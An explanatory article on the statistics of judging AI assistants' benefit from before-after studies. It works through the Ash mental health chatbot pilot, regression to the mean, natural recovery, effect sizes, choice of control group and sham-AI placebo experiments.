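# Measuring whether AI assistants benefit their users when there is no control group

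## What a before-after study measures

An AI assistant benefits its users if they end up better off than they would have been without it. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people either to use the assistant or to join a control group. The control group answers the same questions at the same times but goes without the assistant or gets something else. Many claims of benefit rest instead on a cheaper design, the before-after study, also known as a single-arm or pre-post study. Researchers measure people when they start using the assistant, measure them again some weeks later, and report the change, with no comparison group. Makers of mental health chatbots have published several such studies, and some claims about note-taking software for doctors, coding assistants and general-purpose chatbots rely on the same kind of comparison.

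### The Ash pilot

Ash is a chatbot for mental health support. Slingshot AI, a New York company, built it by further training a general-purpose language model on transcripts from therapy and similar settings. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 American adults recruited through ads on Meta's platforms. The analysis included only people who scored at least 10 on one of two symptom questionnaires at the start and filled in at least one later survey. The researchers excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Participants were surveyed at the start and at weeks 2, 4, 6 and 10.

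The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) asks how often the person has been bothered over the past two weeks by nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood, bad sleep and trouble concentrating. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way and runs from 0 to 21. On both, 10 is the usual cut-off for at least moderate symptoms. Both are self-reports, so a high score is not a diagnosis, and the pilot had no clinical interviews that could have provided one.

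Over ten weeks, the average depression score (PHQ-9) fell from 15.5 to 10.2 and the average anxiety score (GAD-7) from 13.1 to 9.4. The average depression score at week 10 was still just above the score that qualified people for the study. Hull and colleagues report within-group effect sizes of 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety. A within-group effect size is the average change divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread across people, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Participants also reported less loneliness and more time spent with other people.

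Hull and colleagues acknowledge that "improvements may reflect spontaneous remission or placebo effects rather than causal impact." They also argue that the changes exceed published figures for such effects, but that argument has its own problems. In the abstract they submitted in November 2025, they concluded that a model of this kind can deliver "accessible, engaging, effective, and safe" support, and they kept that wording in the third version in January 2026. In a later revision, with 299 participants and up to twelve months of follow-up, they dropped it and concluded only that the findings support the feasibility of such a model. Weaker results don't explain the change, since the ten-week effect sizes in that revision are still 0.93 and 0.79. Calling the model "effective" implies that it caused the improvement, while feasibility concerns only whether people will use it and whether it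 runs as intended. This distinction is easy to lose outside the paper. For example, Slingshot AI listed ten-week changes under the heading "Findings" in slides for the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

*Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, a sympathetic essay in The Hemingway Report newsletter, also says the pilot can show feasibility and correlations between use and outcomes but cannot show that Ash caused the improvement. The essay's author discloses working as a consultant to Slingshot.

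### Benefit and the counterfactual

To see exactly what is missing, it helps to write the definition of benefit down. Take one user, and call the user's week-10 score with the assistant *Y*(1). Call the score the same user would have had at week 10 without it *Y*(0). Statisticians call these the two potential outcomes, and *Y*(0) is the counterfactual for anyone who did use the assistant. Since low scores are good on these questionnaires, the benefit to that user is

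benefit = *Y*(0) − *Y*(1).

Someone who scores 10 with Ash but would have scored 12 without it has benefited by two points, whatever their starting score was.

Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person. The Ash pilot contains many values of *Y*(1) but none of *Y*(0). A randomised trial does not solve this problem for individuals, but it does for averages. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the control group's average score is a fair estimate of what the users' average would have been without the tool.

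A before-after study puts the starting score, call it *B*, in the place where *Y*(0) should be. Adding and subtracting *Y*(0) shows what this does:

*B* − *Y*(1) = [*Y*(0) − *Y*(1)] + [*B* − *Y*(0)].

The left side is the improvement that the researchers observe. On the right, the first bracket is the benefit and the second is the improvement that would have happened without the assistant. The observed improvement equals the benefit only when the second bracket is zero, which means the person would have neither improved nor declined without the assistant.

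It is sometimes reasonable to assume that nothing would have changed without the treatment. If a short-sighted person puts on glasses and can suddenly read the bottom row of the chart, nobody needs a control group, because eyesight does not improve by itself in ten seconds. But depression scores can improve by themselves over ten weeks in people who felt bad enough to answer an ad for a mental health app.

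The same algebra applies to the label "responder". Hull and colleagues used a statistical model to sort people by the shape of their symptom curves, and labelled 48.2% of the 305 participants "non-responders" (57.2% of 299 in the revision) because their scores stayed roughly flat. These labels describe *B* − *Y*(1), but a person's response to Ash is *Y*(0) − *Y*(1). Someone whose scores stayed flat could have benefited a lot if they would otherwise have got worse, and someone whose scores fell steeply might have improved just as much without Ash.

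### What goes into the observed change

In a real study the improvement that would have happened anyway has more than one source, and the measuring adds some apparent change of its own. A workable breakdown is:

observed change = effect of the tool + natural recovery and outside events + regression to the mean + expectation and reporting effects + distortion from who is still measured.

*Natural recovery and outside events.* Users may improve because a bad spell ends, or because they change jobs, make up with their partners or get other treatment. In the Ash pilot, 23.9% of participants were also in psychotherapy and 36.4% were on psychiatric medication. Hull and colleagues found that neither predicted which kind of curve a participant had, which is mildly reassuring, though a yes-or-no item would miss a switch to a better drug in week 2. The time of year can also matter. Van Swearingen,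 Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, asked new Ash users on how many of the past seven days they had left home, and found a rise from 4.83 to 5.10 over four weeks. Those users joined between January and June, when one would expect some rise in the northern hemisphere even without an app.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. It happens because the first score was extreme partly due to a bad week or a gloomy way of answering that day. The pilot selected people this way by requiring a score of at least 10 on either questionnaire.

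*Expectation and reporting effects.* Believing that a tool works can make people feel better. It can also lead them to report milder symptoms when they feel the same, as can wanting to please whoever is asking. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) describes a two-week pilot by the company Spring Health. The 125 participants could earn up to $275, part of it for using the app for a target number of minutes, and Graupensperger acknowledges that the payments may have affected how they reported their symptoms.

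It is debatable whether any of this counts as an effect of the tool. If people feel better because they trust an app, the improvement is real and would not have happened without the app. That is a benefit compared with having no app, but not compared with another app that people would trust equally. If only their questionnaire answers change, and not how they feel, there is no benefit under either comparison.

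Missing scores can distort a before-after comparison, because the people who complete the assessments can differ from those who don't. According to the Hemingway Report, 47% of participants in the Ash pilot did not complete every assessment, and the researchers used imputation, in which a statistical model estimates the missing scores from the available ones. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference between people who answer and people who don't can be. It reports a survey sent to 7,415 former British users after Slingshot withdrew the app there. The 5.3% who replied had completed a median of 10 sessions, compared with 2 for those who did not reply.

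Any of these quantities can be zero or negative, including the effect of the tool. If users would have improved by four points unaided and the chatbot makes them one point worse, a before-after study shows a three-point improvement and does not reveal the harm. An unchanged score is no safer to interpret. Van Swearingen and colleagues worried that a flattering chatbot might inflate people's opinion of themselves, so they asked users how far they agreed that they have special abilities that others lack. The average barely moved, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale. A sharp rise would have been alarming, but the stable average shows that Ash had no effect on grandiosity only if grandiosity would have stayed the same without Ash.

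### Why a larger sample does not help

The four-week Ash study had 1,284 participants, about four times as many as the pilot. Life satisfaction, satisfaction with relationships, sleep quality and days out of the house all improved, each with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if the true average change were zero. Here the true average change is the whole sum above, so a tiny p-value is good evidence that the sum is not zero, but it doesn't indicate how much of the sum came from the tool.

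The arithmetic makes this concrete. For a test of this kind, the statistic *t* that determines the p-value is the average change divided by its standard error, which works out as

*t* = *d* × √*n*,

where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes and *n* is the number of people. Sleep quality improved by *d* = 0.26. The square root of 1,284 is about 35.8, and the product is about 9.3; the reported value is 9.22, the small gap being due to rounding. With 50 users, the same *d* would give a *t* of about 1.8 and miss the conventional threshold of roughly 2. With 1,284, a *d* as small as 0.055 would pass.

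Suppose an app does nothing, and natural recovery alone produces a *d* of 0.2. A study with 50 users will often fail to find a significant change, while a study with 1,284 users will find one almost every time. Adding people reduces random error but doesn't separate the app's effect from other causes of change, so a large before-after study can lead to a more confident wrong conclusion than a small one. Confidence intervals have the same limitation. The revised Ash pilot reports an interval of 0.76 to 1.13 for its effect size for depression, which accounts for chance differences in who was sampled but not for rival explanations such as natural recovery.

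### Two different effect sizes

The number that comes out of a before-after study and the number that comes out of a controlled trial often go by the same name, Cohen's *d*, or by its close relative, Hedges' *g*. They measure different things. An invented example:

| | Start | Week 10 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Controls | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |

If the standard deviation is 5 throughout, the within-group effect size for users is 5.0 / 5 = 1.0. The between-group effect size, which is the difference between users and controls at week 10 divided by the standard deviation, is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. The controls, who never saw the app, have a within-group effect size of 0.7. Two companies with equally good products could therefore advertise effect sizes of 1.0 and 0.3, and a reader comparing the figures will pick the product that was tested without a control group.

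Within-group effect sizes can't be compared or ranked even with each other unless the studies divided the average change by the same quantity, and there are several defensible choices. The Spring Health pilot used the standard deviation at the start, dividing a fall of 1.30 points by 4.10 to get its reported 0.32 for depression. The same calculation for depression in the Ash pilot (a fall of 5.3 points and a starting standard deviation of 4.94) gives about 1.07, but Hull and colleagues report 0.93, so they must have used a larger divisor. The figures of Van Swearingen and colleagues fit division by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

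A controlled result can also be reported in plain questionnaire points, which avoids the problem. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of a maternal health chatbot with 400 participants. At twelve months the groups differed by 0.10 points on the GAD-7 and 0.23 on the PHQ-9. The Ash pilot used the same questionnaires, but the trial's figures are differences between groups of people, so comparing them with Ash's 5.3-point fall doesn't show that one app did twenty times better than the other.

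### Kinds of control group

A control group supplies an estimate of *Y*(0), and the choice of control group decides which *Y*(0) that is.

| Control group | What its members get | What the difference from users still contains |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment, or usual care | Nothing new, or whatever care they would have had | Effect of the tool, plus expectation and reporting effects |
| Waitlist | The same tool after the study ends | The same, plus any effect of being told to wait |
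| Active control | Another plausible tool or activity | Effect of the tool over and above that alternative, plus any gap in how much people expect from the two |
| People who chose not to use the tool | Nothing | Effect of the tool, plus every way in which users and non-users already differed |

With random assignment, no-treatment, waitlist and active control groups all let a study separate the effect of the app from natural recovery, outside events and regression to the mean, since these affect both groups alike. A control group does not automatically remove the bias caused by dropout. If discouraged users quit the app group while everyone stays on the waitlist, the people still being measured in the two groups are no longer comparable.

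An active control is the stricter test of whether the tool itself contributes anything, but the result depends on which treatment the control group receives. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial among distressed university students in which the AI group had lower anxiety after twelve weeks than a group in face-to-face group therapy. If the two groups had ended with equal anxiety, that could have meant that both treatments helped or that neither did.

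Non-users who selected themselves are not a real control group. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active Ash users with people who registered but never became active. The active users reported better mental and physical health, less use of acute care and better functioning at work. The paper rules out a causal reading because both groups were self-selected. People who are coping well may be more likely to keep up with both an app and their medication.

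The right control group depends on what users would do without the product, and there is a little evidence on this for Ash. After Ash's withdrawal from Britain, Stamatis and colleagues surveyed former users about their main source of support. Of those who responded, 27.1% named general-purpose AI tools, 26% said they had none, 8.1% named a private therapist and 4.9% named the National Health Service. The respondents were unusually keen users, so the exact shares are unreliable. Still, a trial should compare Ash with no support for about a quarter of them, and with a tool like ChatGPT for another quarter.

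### What before-after studies are good for

Many useful questions about a product don't depend on what would have happened without it. These include whether people open it more than once, whether they understand it, what annoys them (such as an app repeating itself), and whether the safety procedures run. A before-after study is often the sensible design for these questions.

Graupensperger reports that the chatbot in the Spring Health pilot scored 75 out of 100 for usability, but that participants complained it was "robotic", repeated questions and began every reply with the user's name. About 65% of participants gave neutral or negative ratings for how personal its responses were, and fewer than one in ten strongly agreed that they liked interacting with it. The team enrolled people in three successive groups and changed the prototype between them. The first group wanted guidance on session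 length, so the team added timed sessions, and later participants complained that the timer cut them off mid-discussion. The automatic safety alarm went off for 10 of the 125 participants. Clinicians reviewed each case within two hours and found that none needed a phone call.

The Ash pilot's most solid results are of this kind too. Of the 305 participants, 97% had at least one session in the first two weeks and 43% did in weeks 7 to 10. The company can use these figures to gauge whether people keep using Ash, whatever caused the symptom changes. Safety software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians later confirmed that the system had escalated all of them correctly. The researchers also checked a random 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none. The only uncertainty here is statistical, and a larger sample would reduce it. Zero in 1,200 is compatible with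 a true rate of up to about one missed crisis in 400 sessions.

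## Regression to the mean and natural recovery

When people join a study because they feel bad, regression to the mean and natural recovery both improve their average score, whether or not the study helps them. Researchers can roughly estimate regression to the mean with a short formula, but no such formula exists for natural recovery, so they need evidence from people who went untreated.

### Why a cut-off produces improvement

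A questionnaire score can be treated as a stable level plus temporary variation. The stable level is what the person would score on average over the months around the study. Temporary variation is the difference between a particular score and that level, caused by things like a bad night, an argument at work or a hasty reading of a question. It averages zero across a whole population.

Suppose a study admits everyone who scores at least 10, much as the Ash pilot did. Someone who usually scores 8 gets in if they score 11 in a bad week, while someone who usually scores 12 misses out if they score 9 in a good week. People are therefore more likely to get in when their temporary variation is bad, so in the admitted group the temporary part no longer averages zero, and the group looks worse than it usually is. The follow-up scores come from a different week, so the temporary part averages zero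 again and the group's average score drops, although nobody's stable level has changed.

The average score of people who missed the cut-off rises, but a before-after study doesn't detect this because researchers don't measure those people again. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) shows both changes in the medical costs of chronically ill members of a health plan, over two years in which the plan ran no programme for their conditions. Average costs for the most expensive fifth of members in the first year fell from $20,000–27,000, depending on the illness, to $7,000–10,000 in the second. Average costs for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. If the plan had started a cost-cutting programme for its most expensive members at the beginning of the second year, a before-after study would have shown a large saving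 even if the programme had no effect.

### The size of the drop

The expected drop depends on the population's average score *m*, its standard deviation *s*, the cut-off *c*, and the test-retest correlation *r*, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. An *r* of 1 means that there is no temporary variation, and an *r* of 0 means that there is nothing else. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve),

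expected drop = (1 − *r*) × *s* × *λ*(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − *m*) / *s*.

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the cut-off exceeds the average. The ratio *λ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* divided by the area under the curve to the right of *z*, and it grows as the cut-off rises.

In a normal distribution, the people above the cut-off have an average score of *m* + *s* × *λ*(*z*). Someone who first scores *x* scores *m* + *r* × (*x* − *m*) on average the second time, since *r* is the share of a person's distance from the average that persists. The group's expected second score is therefore *m* + *r* × *s* × *λ*(*z*), and subtracting that from the first average gives the formula.

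In a population with an average score of 8, a standard deviation of 6 and a test-retest correlation of 0.7, a cut-off of 10 gives a *z* of 0.33. The height of the normal curve there is 0.377 and the area to the right is 0.369, so their ratio is about 1.02. The selected group starts with an average of 8 + 6 × 1.02, or about 14.1. Its average on the second test is about 12.3, an improvement of 1.8 points without any help.

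The effect size makes this look bigger than it is, because a cut-off also squeezes the group together. Nobody in it scores below 10, so its scores vary much less than the population's. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, gives the variance of a group selected this way as *s*² × (1 + *zλ* − *λ*²). In the example that works out at 10.7, for a standard deviation of only about 3.3 instead of 6. Dividing 1.8 by 3.3 gives a within-group effect size of about 0.56, which most readers would call moderate, for a tool that does nothing. (Dividing by the standard deviation of the individual changes, about 4.4 here, gives 0.42.)

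The next table covers different correlations and cut-offs, with the average fixed at 8 and the standard deviation at 6. Each cell gives the drop in points expected with a useless tool, followed by the within-group effect size based on the starting standard deviation.

| Test-retest correlation | Cut-off of 10 | Cut-off of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 points (0.19) | 1.0 points (0.39) |
| 0.7 | 1.8 points (0.56) | 3.0 points (1.17) |
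| 0.5 | 3.1 points (0.94) | 5.0 points (1.95) |

Limiting a study to people with worse starting scores makes a useless tool look better. This is a problem because a wrong conclusion would matter most for the people with the worst scores.

These numbers are only an illustration, and real questionnaire scores are not normally distributed. A bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 puts about 9% of people below zero, which is impossible on the PHQ-9. The formula's error can be large. Linden's 2013 paper also tests the formula on 118 people in the control group of a health coaching study, who answered a physical health questionnaire twice, three months apart, without coaching in between. The formula predicted that the 34 people with the worst scores would improve by 3.4 points, but they improved by 8.3.

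Even when the scores meet the formula's assumptions, its inputs are hard to get. The average *m* should describe the population that the participants came from. For an app that recruits through ads, that population is the people who might answer such an ad, and nobody knows their average. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, suggest trying a range of plausible averages and checking which of them still leave a treatment effect. In the example, raising *m* from 5 to 12 shrinks the expected drop from 2.5 points to 1.1. The correlation is also hard to get, because it has to come from people who were not selected by a cut-off. In the example's selected group, the two scores would correlate at only about 0.47, and a company that used that figure in the formula would subtract too much.

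Researchers who know the inputs reasonably well can use the formula before they recruit anyone. Linden's 2026 method tests the observed change against the expected regression instead of against zero. If a company hopes for a 4-point improvement in the example population, a study that tests against zero needs about 10 participants for an 80% chance of a significant result. A study that tests against the 1.8 points expected from regression needs about 33. Linden warns that the correction does not fix any other weakness of a single-group study, including natural recovery.

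### Natural recovery

People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many of them would have felt better a few months later anyway. This improvement can come from regression to the mean, which would happen even if no one's stable level changed, or from natural recovery, in which the stable level improves.

There is no sharp line between regression to the mean and natural recovery. A bad month counts as temporary variation in a year-long study but as part of the stable level in a week-long one. Some researchers reserve "regression to the mean" for measurement error, while others include real ups and downs. The label doesn't affect whether a product deserves credit for an improvement. But the difference matters to users, because a real upturn, unlike a correction of measurement error, changes how they feel.

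*Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (Whiteford, Harris and colleagues, 2012) combined 19 studies of people with untreated depression. People were in remission if they no longer met the diagnostic criteria or had dropped below the threshold on a symptom scale. For adults from primary care, the model's estimated remission rate was 23% within three months, 32% within six months and 53% within a year.

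Rates of recovery without treatment differ a good deal between populations. Whiteford and colleagues found lower rates among people on waitlists and older adults, and higher rates among children and adolescents. Mekonen, Ford and colleagues, in *What is the untreated remission or natural recovery rate*, pooled 16 later studies with a total of 1,422 untreated people. They found a rate of only 11.4% within three months, but 49.2% in studies that lasted six months or longer. The three-month rate is about half of Whiteford's figure, which may be partly because 12 of the 16 studies were waitlist trials. Among young people with depression or anxiety who got no specific treatment, 54% recovered within a year, according to *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*. Both reviews of depression probably lean towards mild and moderate cases, since trials with a waitlist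 often exclude people with severe depression or suicidal thoughts.

The published rates vary so much that it is risky to use just one to estimate how an app's users would have fared without it. Someone who wanted the app to look good could choose 11% for the three-month comparison, instead of the 23% a sceptic might choose.

Remission rates also leave out the people who get worse. In *Watchful waiting for subthreshold depression and anxiety in visually impaired older adults*, researchers only monitored participants with symptoms short of a full disorder for three months. At the end, 34.1% had remitted, but 18.3% had developed a depressive or anxiety disorder. The average depression score fell from 21.3 to 17.5, a within-group effect size of about 0.59 when divided by the starting standard deviation of 6.4. The standard deviation grew to 8.7, as one would expect when a group that started out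 bunched together spreads out again.

Average changes are easier than remission rates to compare with the results of chatbot studies. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, collected the control groups from 107 trials of digital psychological treatments, with 11,803 people. Within eight weeks the controls had improved by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. Many were getting their usual care, which could include medication or therapy, so the waitlist groups are a better guide to what happens without help. The waitlist groups improved by 0.23 within eight weeks and 0.29 between weeks 9 and 24. In *Metacognitive therapy and work-focus for patients with depression*, a trial with people on sick leave, the waitlist group also improved over about nine weeks, by 0.36 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

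Tong and colleagues also found that controls with severe symptoms at the start improved by 0.57 within eight weeks, those with moderate symptoms by 0.32, and those with mild symptoms by 0.12, though the improvement in the mild group could have been chance. The formula for regression predicts this order, but the order could also arise because people with few symptoms have little room to improve. Better usual care for severe cases could also contribute.

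A plateau after an improvement isn't evidence that a programme worked, because regression to the mean and natural recovery can both produce one. *Treating Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults Using Remote Intensive Outpatient Programs* describes an uncontrolled programme whose clients' average depression score fell from 14.66 at intake to 10.05 at discharge and was 9.95 three months later. The paper argues that spontaneous remission was probably not the only cause, since it should have continued after discharge. The programme may well have worked, but regression to the mean also produces a single drop after the measurement used to select clients, followed by a flat line. Natural recovery can level off too, once most of the people who were going to recover have done so.

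### Tools adopted at a peak of workload

Regression to the mean can produce a spurious benefit even when the data don't come from a questionnaire. Suppose a hospital offers AI note-taking software to doctors who spent more than 90 minutes a day on notes last month. Across all its doctors, the average is 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 30, and one month's figure correlates with another's at 0.6. The doctors who get the software start at about 106 minutes a day, and the formula predicts about 87 later even if the software has no effect. On these invented numbers, the hospital would report a saving of about 18 minutes per doctor per day. The saving would be spurious even if the times came straight from computer logs, because last month's workload really was unusual, due to a colleague on leave or a wave of flu.

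Individual users can also mistake a return to normal for a benefit of the tool. A programmer who first tries a coding assistant in the frantic week before a release will find later weeks calmer, whether or not the assistant helped. The opposite bias occurs if people try new tools mostly in quiet weeks, when they have time to learn them. Their workload will then tend to rise afterwards, and a useful tool may look like a burden. Anyone relying on a before-after figure from a workplace would want to know why people started using the tool when they did.

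Doctors who prescribe an extreme amount today are likely to be less extreme tomorrow, as the MIT economist Amy Finkelstein points out in *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?* (2020). So when the US Medicare agency sent strongly worded letters to heavy prescribers of an antipsychotic drug, a fall in their prescribing would not by itself have shown that the letters worked. But researchers had randomly chosen who got the letters, so they could show that the letters reduced overprescribing by 11%. An earlier randomised trial of milder letters, about other drugs, had found no effect.

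### The Camden trial

Finkelstein also worked on the best-known demonstration of regression to the mean in health care, a trial of a programme run by the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey. The programme works with patients who are often hospitalised. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visits them at home, takes them to appointments and helps them apply for benefits. The programme was famous, and federal funding had spread versions of it to other cities. Before the trial, the only evidence of its impact was a before-after analysis of 36 participants and a comparison of 149 participants with similar patients outside the programme.

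*Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. All had complex medical and social problems and at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group were back in hospital. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, the programme group's rate was 0.82 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.97 points lower to 7.61 points higher. This result is compatible with a modest benefit but not a large one. A lack of contact is unlikely to explain it, since patients in the programme received 7.6 home visits on average.

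In the programme group, the share of patients admitted to hospital fell from 100% in the six months before enrolment to about 62% in the six months after. Without a control group, this fall of 38 percentage points would have made the programme look successful, but the control group had a similar fall. The trial's entry rule explains most of the fall, because it required every patient to have had an admission in the earlier period.

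The choice of "before" period mattered just as much. Admissions had climbed steeply in the half-year before enrolment. The same patients' chance of an admission was 29 percentage points higher after the programme than in the period from 12 to 18 months before it. Depending on the baseline, the same data could make the programme look very successful or very harmful, and the control group shows that it was neither.

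The trial doesn't separate regression to the mean from natural recovery, and it didn't need to, because patients were randomly assigned. Some patients had probably just had an unlucky six months and others were recovering from a real illness, but both groups would have had similar proportions of each.

### Repeated baselines and run-in periods

One way for a company without a control group to reduce regression to the mean is to measure people several times before they get the product and apply the cut-off to each person's average. Temporary variation partly cancels out in an average, so Linden divides its variance by the number of measurements. In the example with a cut-off of 10, the expected drop shrinks from 1.8 points with one baseline measurement to 1.0 with two and 0.7 with three. This works only if the measurements are far enough apart, because averaging two questionnaires from the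 same bad week removes little more than the effect of careless answers. Averaging does not correct for natural recovery.

Extra baselines also help because people often report worse moods and symptoms the first time they answer a set of questions than they do later, for no apparent reason. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls this initial elevation. It cites four studies that found small to medium effects, and a strong effect among several thousand college students, though it also notes some contrary evidence. If the first questionnaire is only practice, initial elevation is less likely to be mistaken for improvement.

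A better method is to select people on one measurement and count the change from a second. In the simple model, this removes regression to the mean completely. The group that scored 14.1 at screening scores 12.3 on the second measurement, so if the study uses 12.3 as the baseline, a tool with no effect shows no change. Some of the regression comes back if the study also excludes everyone who scores below 10 on the second measurement, because it is then selecting on that measurement too.

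In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) show how much measured improvement can depend on the choice of starting point. They studied 8,744 patients of a Swedish online therapy clinic, who filled in questionnaires when they signed up and again when treatment began, typically about seven weeks later. During that wait, depression scores fell by 0.38 standard deviations and insomnia scores by 0.58. Social anxiety barely changed on one questionnaire and improved slightly on another. A before-after study that used the sign-up score as its baseline would have counted all of this early improvement as an effect of the therapy.

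The usual explanation for improvement during a wait is that people sign up at a low point and then drift back to normal. If so, patients who waited longer should have improved more, but they improved only slightly more. Huhn and colleagues attribute about 19% of the fall in depression scores and 8% of the fall in insomnia scores to the length of the wait. In their simulation of symptoms that drift around a person's usual level, time accounted for at least 60%. Most of the drop in patients' actual scores was about the same however long they had waited. The clinic also had no fixed cut-off score, so the regression formula probably doesn't explain much of the drop. Patients may have overstated their symptoms at sign-up to make sure they got help, or felt relieved after talking to a clinician. We can't tell which from the data, and the differences in waiting time were not random.

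A second baseline might therefore remove much of the false improvement, even if it is taken soon after sign-up. But Huhn and colleagues don't know when the drop happened between sign-up and the start of treatment. If it happened only when people logged in to begin treatment, perhaps because help was now available, a questionnaire a week earlier would have missed it.

In a run-in period, everyone signs up, waits a few weeks without the product and answers the questionnaire several times, so the researchers can see whether scores were already improving before the product arrived. The run-in has to come after people sign up, because trends from before then can be misleading. In Camden, admissions were rising until the patients enrolled, so anyone who used a long record from before enrolment to predict later admissions would have credited the programme with even more than 38 points.

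Even a well-placed run-in relies on many assumptions. Recovery doesn't follow a straight line, so three weeks of slow improvement are a poor guide to the next ten, and people may start a new job or prescription in the same week as the app. Some will feel better and leave during the run-in, so those who stay will differ from those who signed up. Answering the questionnaires may also help a little. Tong and colleagues found four control groups, with 192 people in total, in which researchers did little more than repeatedly ask about symptoms. Those people improved by 0.52 standard deviations between weeks 9 and 24, compared with 0.29 for people on waitlists. Four small groups are limited evidence, but if regular questions do make people feel better, researchers who keep asking them after the app is introduced will attribute that improvement to the app as well.

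## Expectation effects and self-reported benefit

Regression to the mean and natural recovery would improve users' scores even if they didn't know what the tool was for. Other parts of a before-after change depend on what users think of the tool, because they already know what the AI assistant is supposed to do for them when they are asked whether it did.

### Four effects that look alike in a survey

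Expecting a tool to help can change the outcome itself. Someone who trusts a mental health chatbot may become more hopeful, and someone who trusts a coding assistant may start a task they would otherwise have put off. Researchers can look for this effect with a sham tool, which resembles the real one but lacks the part that is supposed to work. If people given the sham do better than people given no tool, on a measure that doesn't rely on their opinion, expectation has probably changed the outcome.

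Expectations can change the benefit users report without changing the benefit they get. People who estimate how much time an assistant saved them have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and their general opinion of AI can influence that guess. Comparing their answers with computer logs or test results would reveal this. No log exists for mood, so researchers have to rely on partial substitutes, such as interviews by a clinician who doesn't know who used the assistant.

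Psychologists use the term "demand effects" for answers that people give to please the investigator. People may say that a tool helped when they know it made little difference, out of politeness or because their employer is paying for it. To measure this, researchers could let a random half of the participants answer anonymously, to someone with no stake in the result, and compare their answers with those of the other half.

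The novelty of a new tool may lead people to pay more attention to their work or their mood for a few weeks. Repeated measurements over several months would show whether the benefit lasts, provided that a control group goes without the tool for just as long. An early measurement can also understate the lasting benefit, because people get better at using a tool with practice.

Some outcomes are more exposed to these effects than others.

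| Outcome | Expectation changes the outcome | Expectation changes only the report | Wish to please | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Felt effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated time saved | Only if the real saving changes | Yes, more than any other outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Logged time | Through effort, or through when people use the tool | No | Only if people work harder when watched | Yes, while extra effort lasts |
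| Test scores | Through effort or strategy | No | Only if people try harder when watched | Yes, while extra effort lasts |

### Experiments with a sham AI

Some researchers have tested expectation directly by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is none. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments in which people unscrambled letters to form words. In the second, 75 people each tackled 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They believed that the AI measured their stress through a webcam and chose puzzles of a suitable difficulty, but the puzzles came in random order both times. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 61% either way, or just over 24, but afterwards they still rated their performance more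 highly with the AI than without it.

The first experiment, with 255 people in three groups, also found no effect on the number of puzzles solved. It used two descriptions of an AI, but only the description of an AI that supposedly reacted to people's errors raised their expectations. That description also raised their ratings of their own performance afterwards. Kosch and colleagues noticed that people in the second experiment who expected more help from the AI did relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). But the sham raised the average expectation by about three puzzles without raising average performance, so the correlation is weak evidence that belief made anyone better at puzzles.

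In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) did find a small effect on performance. They showed 64 people a letter for a twentieth of a second and asked which of two letters it had been. The participants wore electrodes, supposedly so that an AI could adapt the pace to their stress. When they were told the AI was on, they averaged 604 milliseconds and got 90.1% right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when they were told it was off. Participants were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first, so practice had a larger effect on speed. Kloft and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions, but in a before-after study everyone starts without the AI, so the gain from practice would count as a benefit of the AI.

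Belief may not have caused the seven-millisecond difference. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the difference was no larger among them than among the rest. The experiment also tested whether a negative description would lower expectations. About half the participants read that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse, but they were about as optimistic as the others. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 people and made about half of them pass a quiz on it before continuing. Those who had to pass the quiz were less optimistic, but on average they still expected to be faster with the AI. A disclaimer on a product page, which few people read that closely, would probably do little to remove expectation effects.

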